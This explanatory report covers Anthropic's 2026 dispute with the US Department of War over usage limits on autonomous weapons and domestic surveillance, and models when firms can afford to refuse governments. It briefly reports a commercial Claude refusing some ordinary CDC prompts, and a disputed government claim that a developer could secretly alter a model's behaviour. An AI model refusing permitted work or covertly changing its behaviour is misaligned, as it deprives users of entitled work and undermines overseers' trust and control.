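# Commercial retaliation against AI companies that set usage limits, and how competition affects their willingness to refuse governments

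## What usage limits are and what counts as retaliation

A usage limit is a rule in a published policy or contract that forbids customers from using an artificial intelligence model in certain ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and most other large developers set such limits and also sell to governments, which sometimes want uses that the limits forbid. The main case so far dates from early 2026, when the US Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense) demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

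In this report, a company refusal is a developer's decision to reject a customer's demand to lift a usage limit. A model refusal is a trained model declining a particular request, which can happen regardless of the contract's terms. An all-lawful-purposes term is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the supplier.

### Where a limit can sit

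A developer can restrict use through a published policy, a negotiated contract, the model's training, or filters outside the model. Training and filters enforce the rules in the policy and contract, but they can be stricter or looser than those rules. OpenAI (2026) made much the same distinction between policy-level restrictions and model-level safeguards in a reply to Amnesty International.

Suppose an analyst at the Department of War has phone location data bought from a data broker and asks a model to list the people who attended a protest in an American city last Saturday.

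Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people's location, movements or associations without their consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. The request clearly breaks this rule, but the analyst may still get the list. If Anthropic's monitoring later detects the use, the company can warn the user or suspend or end access. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time without asking customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the latest text on 8 October 2026, with effect from 12 November. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021.

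A contract can replace the general usage policy with terms for one customer. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may allow selected government bodies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, and the design or use of weapons remain. So the same analysis of a crowd in a foreign capital might be allowed, while the analyst's request would still be forbidden. OpenAI reached a similar result by amending its contract. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes added wording that rules out deliberate tracking of US persons, including with commercially bought personal data. If the contract simply allowed all lawful purposes, the department could buy and analyse such data whenever the law let it. Because both parties must ordinarily agree to change a signed contract, demands to lift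 a limit, and companies' refusals, usually arise over contract terms.

Training shapes how the model itself behaves. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, whose January 2026 version directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even when Anthropic itself asks. A model trained on it might decline to list protesters, but it might comply if the analyst supplied only coordinates and a time and never mentioned a protest. Only someone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it. For a closed model that is the developer, which can also supply a different model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), a law essay critical of the constitution, points out that Anthropic told TIME magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".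 Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military models at all, which is a stronger claim than the quote supports, since the quote leaves open how much of the constitution applies to them. His further point, that the limits at stake in the 2026 dispute were contractual, does not depend on that conclusion.

Finally, filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check requests and answers. A filter might detect the location file and block the reply. Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy, and it lets vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity apply for adjusted filters. Whoever operates the servers controls the filters. OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War only through the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.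 If OpenAI had given the department a copy of the model to run on its own machines, the department could have left the classifiers out.

A model may decline lawful requests even when a ministry's contract allows all lawful purposes, or answer requests that a strict contract forbids. A government that wants unrestricted use therefore has reason to ask about training and filters as well as contract wording, and a company that accepts the government's wording may still limit what the model does. OpenAI makes this argument for its own deal. It also claims that other laboratories, which are its competitors and which it doesn't name, had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

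### How a model reaches a defence ministry

A ministry can buy a model directly from its developer, under what US procurement law calls a prime contract. It can also get access through a cloud provider that offers several developers' models, or buy a contractor's product that includes a model. For example, US Central Command used Claude within Maven, an intelligence-analysis platform from the software company Palantir.

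Each seller in these chains passes on the developer's terms. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that contain it. In the February version of its cloud terms, Google (2026) required customers and resellers to agree not to break the rules or allow third parties to break them. Optro, a software vendor, refers its customers to the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business in its *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026). OpenAI now requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but applications that only use a model to power their features don't need approval.

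Such terms have force several steps away because the developer can threaten to cut off access. It may have no contract with the ministry, but if it disconnects the contractor, the ministry's tool stops working. The contractor therefore has its own reason to keep the ministry within the limits. These limits are harder to enforce when the developer is three steps removed, because it may not know what an analyst typed, especially on a classified network. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited".

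If a government bars a developer, every contractor whose product uses that developer's model has to find a replacement, which can be slow. Abiri cites press accounts that Central Command was still using Claude through Maven during the March 2026 strikes on Iran, after a government-wide ban, because the model was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

A developer that sells directly to the government takes on an obligation that commercial sellers rarely face. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for business lawyers, that federal defence contracts normally contain a disputes clause requiring the contractor to keep working as the contracting officer directs until the dispute is resolved. A developer has the right to decline new terms, but it would probably be in breach if it stopped work under terms it had already signed. The stoppage would also go into the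 performance record that officials consult before awarding later contracts.

### What the published policies forbid

The main developers' published policies differ most on weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI ban weapons work in general terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not name weapons, although it bans facilitating violence. xAI, which develops the Grok models, publishes its current policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). That policy bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons but does not mention conventional ones.

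| Developer | Weapons | Surveillance | High-stakes decisions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No design, production or operation, including targeting and fire control | No tracking without consent, facial recognition, predictive policing or battlefield management | None in law enforcement or criminal justice; elsewhere a qualified person must review and the individual must know AI was involved | Contracts with certain government customers |
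| OpenAI | No development, procurement or use, conventional weapons included | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling with private data; no real-time remote biometric identification in public | No automation without human review, national security and intelligence included | Case by case, for a named partner and use |
| Google | No clause naming weapons | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision | Where public benefit substantially outweighs harm, among other grounds |
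| SpaceXSI | No biological, chemical or mass-destruction weapons | No clause naming surveillance; bans stalking, espionage and privacy violations | No high-stakes automated decisions on matters such as credit, jobs, housing or medicine | None stated for these uses |

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI already had categories on weapons and on surveillance. All but the Chinese developer DeepSeek had some rule on high-stakes uses. OpenAI has since changed the wording of its rule. Its October 2025 *Usage policies* required human review of high-stakes "decisions", while the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 uses "actions", which also covers transactions and submissions, and adds intelligence work to the list.

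Microsoft and Meta also set usage limits. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* for its AI services requires appropriate human oversight when an application may seriously affect a person's legal or financial position. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies to send the company a detailed request if their intended use of its Llama models is prohibited.

For a defence ministry, the exceptions to a usage policy matter more than the bans. OpenAI's public policy bans the use of its services for weapons, but under its July 2026 principles, uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" and instead receive heightened scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies those principles to its existing work for the Department of War. Anthropic seems to make similar exceptions. Its policy bans targeting outright, but the two limits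 it defended in 2026 were far narrower, and according to press accounts that Abiri cites, Claude has helped identify targets inside Maven. Anthropic's contracts most likely already allowed much that its public policy forbids. Published policies are therefore probably the wrong documents to use for ranking developers' readiness to refuse governments.

### Four outcomes of a refusal

The mildest outcome is a lost sale. After thousands of its employees protested, Google declined to seek further work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to label objects in drone footage, and gave up that revenue. It remained a defence supplier, and Trope records that over the next three years it won work on corrosion detection for Navy ships and Air Force aircraft maintenance, as well as part of a large CIA cloud contract.

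Retaliation is a penalty that extends beyond the disputed deal and is imposed because of a refusal or public criticism. Anthropic says its designation as a supply-chain risk was retaliation. In late March 2026, a federal district court blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case proceeds and is not a final judgment.

Spillover loss is business lost with customers who are not party to the dispute but fear its consequences. For example, a hospital chain that sells nothing to the military might drop the developer in case federal health agencies come to disapprove of it. If a defence contractor removes the model because an order requires it to, that loss is a direct effect of the penalty rather than spillover. Lifting the order should bring the contractor's business back, but other customers may remain afraid after it is lifted.

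Substitution means that a rival supplies what the refusing company would not. When substitution is complete, the refusing company loses a customer and the government still gets the use it wanted. On 27 February 2026, during the Anthropic dispute, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI says it kept the same two limits and added a third, so the extent to which this was substitution depends on what the contract allows.

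Several of these can follow from one refusal, and it is hard to tell retaliation from a customer's ordinary freedom to choose its suppliers. The easiest thing to check is whether the action reaches beyond the customer's own purchases. A department that stops buying from a company is choosing its own suppliers, but it goes further if it forbids its contractors to deal with the company or has other agencies cut it off. A department that also cancels its unrelated contracts with the company falls in between. It may have decided in good faith that a supplier with firm limits is unreliable, or it may be punishing the company, and the scope of the cancellation is not enough to tell which.

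Motive has to be inferred from other evidence, beginning with the record of reasons. Security concerns that officials recorded before the refusal and investigated by the usual procedure suggest supplier choice. A finding that first appears days after a public quarrel, with statements that cite the company's attitude, suggests retaliation. The treatment of comparable suppliers is also evidence. Trope notes that after the Pentagon terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for default on the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, it kept considering their bids, as it usually does after such terminations. If default on a major weapons programme does not normally lead to exclusion, exclusion for declining a contract term needs a special explanation. However, a few cases are weak evidence of normal practice, and a government could fairly reply that software its supplier can alter or switch off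 remotely poses a risk that an undelivered aircraft does not.

A closer comparison would be with a rival that set the same limits. If the department accepted from OpenAI the same restrictions it penalised Anthropic for, the restrictions themselves can hardly have been the danger. This comparison works only if the two sets of terms match, and the parties' own descriptions are not enough to establish that.

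The government's conduct after the penalty is also evidence of whether the penalty was retaliation, though it is easy to read too much into it. Continued use of a product in combat may cast doubt on a finding that its maker endangers national security, but it is also consistent with a sincere finding if the software takes months to replace. A dated removal plan, drawn up when the department made the finding and then followed, would suggest that the finding was sincere. An offer to withdraw the finding as soon as the company signed the disputed term would be strong evidence that it was not.

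## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

### The contract and the demand

In July 2025 the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. American defence and intelligence agencies had already used Claude for about a year. Since March 2025 the department had also been running Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest account of the relationship is the list of undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in August 2026.

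Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the commercial product. As of January 2026, the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which identify a target, decide that they may attack and fire without human involvement. The court papers call this lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were in force when the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Fox News reported in *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* that Claude was still the only commercial AI system approved for classified use when Anthropic sued in March 2026.

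The department's position changed in the autumn of 2025. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, took over its AI work in August and began to examine Anthropic's contracts. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) summarises his account of the dispute, which he gave on a podcast. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from its second lawsuit, the department first insisted on an all-lawful-purposes term in September, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The term would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

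On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all suppliers by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, he wrote of using models "free from usage policy constraints". Any concession to Anthropic would then have been an exception to a general rule.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. The court describes the private talks as consistently respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't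 allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. This account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

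The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, since Anthropic could have avoided both by signing. This suggests that Hegseth was using the designation as leverage at that point, though he may also have had security concerns.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

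### The measures that followed

President Trump acted first, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

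A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. But he required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

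Anthropic told customers the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban. In its view, a designation could apply only to the use of Claude on Department of War contract work.

Civilian agencies moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on Friday, the day of Trump's post. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorise a Claude model. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile had issued stop-work orders.

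Hegseth signed two formal determinations on 3 March, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defence procurement statute on supply-chain risk, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Michael wrote the risk analysis behind them, arguing that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. The risk rose, he wrote, when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and claimed a role in approving operations, and rose further when the company used the negotiations for publicity and grew hostile in the press. Anthropic did not see this analysis until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

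The letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here". The district court found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company. It inferred that the government was punishing Anthropic publicly while holding private talks that might still have produced a deal. Officials can negotiate with a supplier they distrust, particularly one whose software they are using in a war. But it is odd for them to be close to signing a contract with a company they believe may sabotage their systems, unless signing would remove that worry.

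Also on 4 March, The Information published a note that Amodei had written to staff on 27 February. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement with the department as "safety theater" and said the government disfavoured Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. Amodei (2026) apologised for the note's tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The government later cited the note in court, but it cannot have influenced determinations signed the day before it was published.

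Amodei also pointed out that the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, not to their other work. Customers therefore had two conflicting statements from the same official within a week, one of which he had called final.

### The phase-out and what remains

In a memo on 5 March (6 March according to Anthropic's brief), the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The ban also had to be included in all current and future contracts. The department cancelled the $200 million agreement and asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required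 and the government allowed.

The lawsuits did not stop the removal. The district court blocked the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans, provisionally in March and permanently in August, but it left the department free to change suppliers. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let the FASCSA exclusion stand while it heard the case and upheld it in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed that request on 18 November.

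It is less clear whether the department has stopped using Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports Michael's statement that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic by 10 September. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic, about a month later than a 180-day count would put it. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, which suggests the company had already gone.

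On 20 November, however, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposted the exchange, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for the things that Anthropic refuses to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

If the department still uses Anthropic's models, it most likely does so for cybersecurity. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. According to press reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying it within weeks. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling. The department has probably stopped using Claude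 in most combat and classified systems while continuing some narrower use of Anthropic's models. The 90% figure does not settle this because it covers only classified work and predates the deadline.

### The department's reasons

Trump and Hegseth presented the dispute as a question of who commands the military. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary, and Congress makes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, the law already limits what an all-lawful-purposes term allows, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making a decision that belongs to elected officials. Hegseth called this a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier of software, engines and ammunition attached its own conditions, a commander would have to know all of them before giving an order.

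Fox News reported that Pentagon officials also said the department already did not permit the two uses. They said humans remained in the loop for lethal decisions and the military did not conduct domestic surveillance. The department could therefore claim that it was defending a principle and had no plan to do either of the things that worried Anthropic.

Michael made a more practical case on the podcast. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator may be unable to identify the target by eye, whereas an autonomous interceptor could respond in time, and at low risk because the collision happens in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones on its own while soldiers sleep at their base. In such cases, people could die while the military waits for a human decision or a supplier's permission. He expected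 China to give its weapons more autonomy and wanted the American military to do the same with drone swarms and underwater vehicles. He needed a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

Both systems are defensive and endanger few bystanders, so they are good examples against a ban on every autonomous weapon. But Anthropic's objection was that Claude is not reliable enough to control such weapons, and the examples do not show that it is. They also qualify the officials' reassurance, because although the department may well have had no autonomous weapon running on Claude in February 2026, Michael was explaining why he would want one later, when the limit would have applied.

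After the designation, Michael put more weight on how Anthropic trains its models. In March he told CNBC that a company's policy preferences, "baked into the model", could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). He was presumably worried that a contractor would use Claude to help design armour and the model's values would make the work worse without anyone noticing. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he called the designation "not meant to be punitive".

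This argument concerns model behaviour, so it would still apply if Anthropic dropped both usage limits. It is also hard to confine to Anthropic, because other developers train their models to behave in ways they prefer too. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company.

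### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Language models make mistakes that their developers neither intend nor predict, and these are more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision, because people are less likely to catch them. In a weapon, such a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. The company offered joint research on reliability, so it seems to have expected the limit to loosen as the models improved.

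The department tests every Claude model before using it in operations, so it could address concerns about reliability by keeping Claude out of weapons until it performed well enough. If Anthropic had trusted the department to do so, the company would have had little need for a contractual limit. Doubts about reliability are a reason for someone to restrict Claude's use in weapons, but the dispute was about whether the department's own restraint was enough.

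Arguing Anthropic's case on surveillance, Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes how Americans can be watched "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Legislators could tolerate the tracing of a few protesters through their phone data partly because it was slow work. A model could trace everyone in the city, and an all-lawful-purposes term would prevent this only where the law prohibited it. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

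Anthropic's public statement of 27 February went further and called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. This moral objection would still apply if the models improved.

One objection is that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that a company that fills them by contract is legislating without a mandate. Anthropic replies that it was only withholding its own product. It accepted that the department could choose another vendor, and it did not go to court to keep its contract. This reply is persuasive while there are other vendors, but it would be weaker if the military could get a capability from only one company. Claude was close to that position on classified networks in early 2026.

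Anthropic also told the court that giving up the two limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. Its founders set it up as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. A developer that has recruited staff and raised money on a promise to pursue such a purpose has something to lose by breaking it.

### Where the accounts differ

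Both sides agree that Anthropic refused to drop limits on two uses. They disagree about how much control the company wanted over everything else.

In his risk analysis, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies ever asking for one. In a later declaration, Michael traced the claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The district court took this as an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Anthropic may have thought it was softening an absolute ban, while Michael, who had the 90-second missile in mind, may have heard that he would have to call the company first.

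A second disagreement concerns the use of Claude in a real operation. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about that use, and Michael understood the executive to be questioning whether it was proper. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The California court stressed that Amodei had told the department, before any of the measures, that Anthropic had no objection. It also noted that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. The administrative record does not make clear whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical.

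The parties also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the department was running it. Michael wrote that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that a deployed model is static, and that the company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence and eventually argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. That is possible, but if the risk existed regardless of the contract, signing on 27 February would not have removed it, and Hegseth had offered to drop the threat of designation if Anthropic signed.

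The D.C. Circuit gave weight to incidents in which restrictions inside Claude had, more than once, stopped it from doing what government users asked. The example in the California record comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The refusals had no evident connection to either of the two limits, and the agency was not using Claude Gov.

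Michael's latest version of the dispute is the broadest. In the November interview he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Department of War if not weapons developers. Anthropic's public usage policy does prohibit both. But the department had its own, looser policy, and by February Anthropic had offered to give up nearly everything except the two limits. His claim is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete, as a description of what the company refused that month.

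He may still have a point about contractors. A missile manufacturer that buys Claude on ordinary commercial terms is bound by Anthropic's public usage policy, including its ban on weapons design, even if the department has negotiated looser terms for itself. The department's proposed clause would have freed its contractors and subcontractors from those restrictions too. The court noted that Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions, but did not say whether the company would have dropped them for such a manufacturer.

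## A simple model of when a company can afford to refuse

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. If those vendors would allow the uses Anthropic refused, Anthropic stood to lose the work without preventing those uses. If they had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had to accept the limits or go without. How much a company loses by refusing therefore depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend partly on what they expect the company to do. A two-company game, like those economists use to study price wars, helps show when refusing is in a company's interest.

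### Two companies and one demand

Suppose that two developers sell to the same government, which demands that both lift a usage limit. Each company either holds the limit or accepts the demand, and it has to decide before it knows the other's choice. Five quantities determine the result:

- *v* is the value of the government contract.
- *b* is what a company gains if both companies' limits survive. Money is only part of this, since founders and staff may care about the limit for its own sake.
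- *x* is the business a company takes from its rival by accepting while the rival holds.
- *r* is the goodwill a company gains by holding alone, such as new customers and recruits.
- *P* is the penalty the government imposes on a company that holds alone.

If both companies refuse, the government has nobody else to buy from and gives in, so each earns v + b. If both accept, each earns v. If only one accepts, it earns v + x, and the company that refused loses the contract and earns r − P.

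| | Rival holds | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | v + b | r − P |
| **Company accepts** | v + x | v |

If a company expects its rival to hold, it gets v + b from holding and v + x from accepting, so holding is better if b > x. If it expects its rival to accept, it gets r − P from holding and v from accepting, so holding is better if r − P > v, which means the goodwill has to be worth more than the penalty and the lost contract combined.

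In the 2026 dispute, P would include the supply-chain-risk designations, r would include any customers who came to Anthropic because it refused, and x would include whatever business OpenAI's agreement took from Anthropic. The numbers below are only illustrative and start from v = 200, b = 100, x = 60, P = 150 and r = 50.

| Change from the starting values | Both hold | Holds alone | Accepts alone | Both accept | Stable outcomes |
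|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | −100 | 260 | 200 | Both hold, or both accept |
| x = 150 | 300 | −100 | 350 | 200 | Both accept |
| r = 400 | 300 | 250 | 260 | 200 | Both hold |
| x = 150 and r = 400 | 300 | 250 | 350 | 200 | One holds and the other accepts |

An outcome is stable if neither company could do better by changing its own choice while the other's stayed the same. With the starting values, two outcomes are stable. If both companies hold, one that switched to accepting would earn 260 instead of 300. If both accept, one that switched to holding would earn −100 instead of 200. Both companies prefer the outcome in which both hold, but if both are accepting, neither can reach it by acting alone.

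Raising x to 150 creates a prisoner's dilemma. Accepting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies accept and earn 200 each, although each would earn 300 if both held. If x returns to 60 and r rises to 400, holding is the better choice even if the rival accepts.

When x and r are both high, each company wants to do the opposite of its rival. One sells to customers who value the limit, and the other takes the government's business. But one company refusing while another signs does not show that this case applies, because the company that refused may have misjudged its rival or cared more about the limit than its rival did.

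With the starting values, each company's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general condition for when cooperation is worth the risk. In this model, a company that holds while its rival accepts is 300 worse off than if it had accepted too, but one that accepts while its rival holds is only 40 worse off than if it had held. A company should therefore hold only if it is more than 300/340, or about 88%, sure that its rival will. Even with no penalty, the threshold would be 79%, because a company that held alone would still lose the contract.

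Refusing is harder when there are more suppliers. Suppose a company has three rivals and the government needs only one of them to agree. The company must be 88% sure that all three will also refuse, which means being about 96% sure of each if they decide independently.

Differences between companies can help, though. Suppose x = 60 for both companies, but r = 400 for one and r = 50 for the other. The company with more goodwill to gain will hold whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, it will hold too, since 300 is more than 260. A developer with a secure private market could therefore make refusal affordable for one without such a market, provided that b > x for the second company.

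### "Someone else will do it"

So far the game has included only the companies' own gains and losses. Suppose the disputed use would cause harm H to other people, and that if the company refused, a rival would supply it with probability q. Refusal then averts (1 − q)H of harm on average. If H is 1,000 and q is 0.9, it averts 100. In the starting example, a company that refuses alone loses 300. If it weighed harm to others equally with its own losses, and H were 1,000, it would refuse only if q were below 0.7.

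The same reasoning applies to the government's fears. If the use is valuable, as Michael argued of missile defence, the country loses only (1 − q) of that value when a company refuses. An official who says many other vendors are ready therefore has a weaker case for treating one company's refusal as a danger to national security.

Philosophers have discussed this argument mostly in connection with weapons. Glover conceded in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) that anyone who judges decisions entirely by their consequences will find it very hard to challenge. Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. In one of his examples, Hong Kong police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, and Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, responded that they could buy it from the United States.

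Even on its own terms, the argument holds only if a rival would supply the same thing just as soon and on the same scale. Christensen points out that an extra seller can lower prices, so the buyer gets more weapons than it otherwise would. An extra AI supplier could likewise lower the price of each query. A government that could afford to trace everyone at one protest might then be able to afford it for every protest.

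The time a rival needs to replace the company also matters. If the harmful use would run for five years and replacement takes six months, refusal averts a tenth of the harm even when q is 1. *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*, a 2023 article in Defense One by a Stimson Center researcher, explains why replacing an arms supplier is slow. Advanced systems may have only one or a few producers, and a military that switches suppliers has to rebuild its training and maintenance around the new equipment. Software is easier to deliver than tanks, but a new model also needs testing, clearance for classified networks and connections to other systems. But refusal may only postpone some of the harm. If the government wants one list of protesters and is willing to wait, a six-month delay averts very little.

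The quality of the substitute can strengthen or weaken the case for refusal. Suppose the rival's model causes k times as much harm as the refusing company's would have. Refusal then averts (1 − qk)H. If q = 0.9 and the two models are equally harmful (k = 1), refusal averts 10% of the harm. A weak substitute that finds fewer protesters might have k = 0.7, which raises that share to 37%. But a substitute that often names the wrong people might have k = 1.3, and refusal would then increase the harm by 17%. A company that believes it makes the most reliable model therefore has a serious argument for staying and negotiating, though it also has an obvious interest in believing this.

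The probability q also depends on what companies believe about each other. With the starting values in the game, a company accepts if it thinks its rival will accept, and the rival reasons the same way. "Someone else will do it" is then true only because both companies believe it. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) describes similar cases, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, although no single person's act seems to matter. Each of four AI suppliers could truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent no harm, even if refusal by all four would prevent all of it.

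An open refusal can change these beliefs. Glover thought that acts of moral independence help to create a climate with less social pressure, and a refusal may likewise show a hesitant rival that it would not be alone. But a refusal can also raise q if the government punishes the company severely, because rivals learn what could happen to them if they hold out alone.

Other replies apply even when refusing prevents no harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) considers the objection that if one company does not build a harmful model, another will, and may do it worse. It answers that comparing outcomes alone misses the importance of integrity, because people care whether they are the ones who build it. Christensen discusses an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead.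 The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong to accept.

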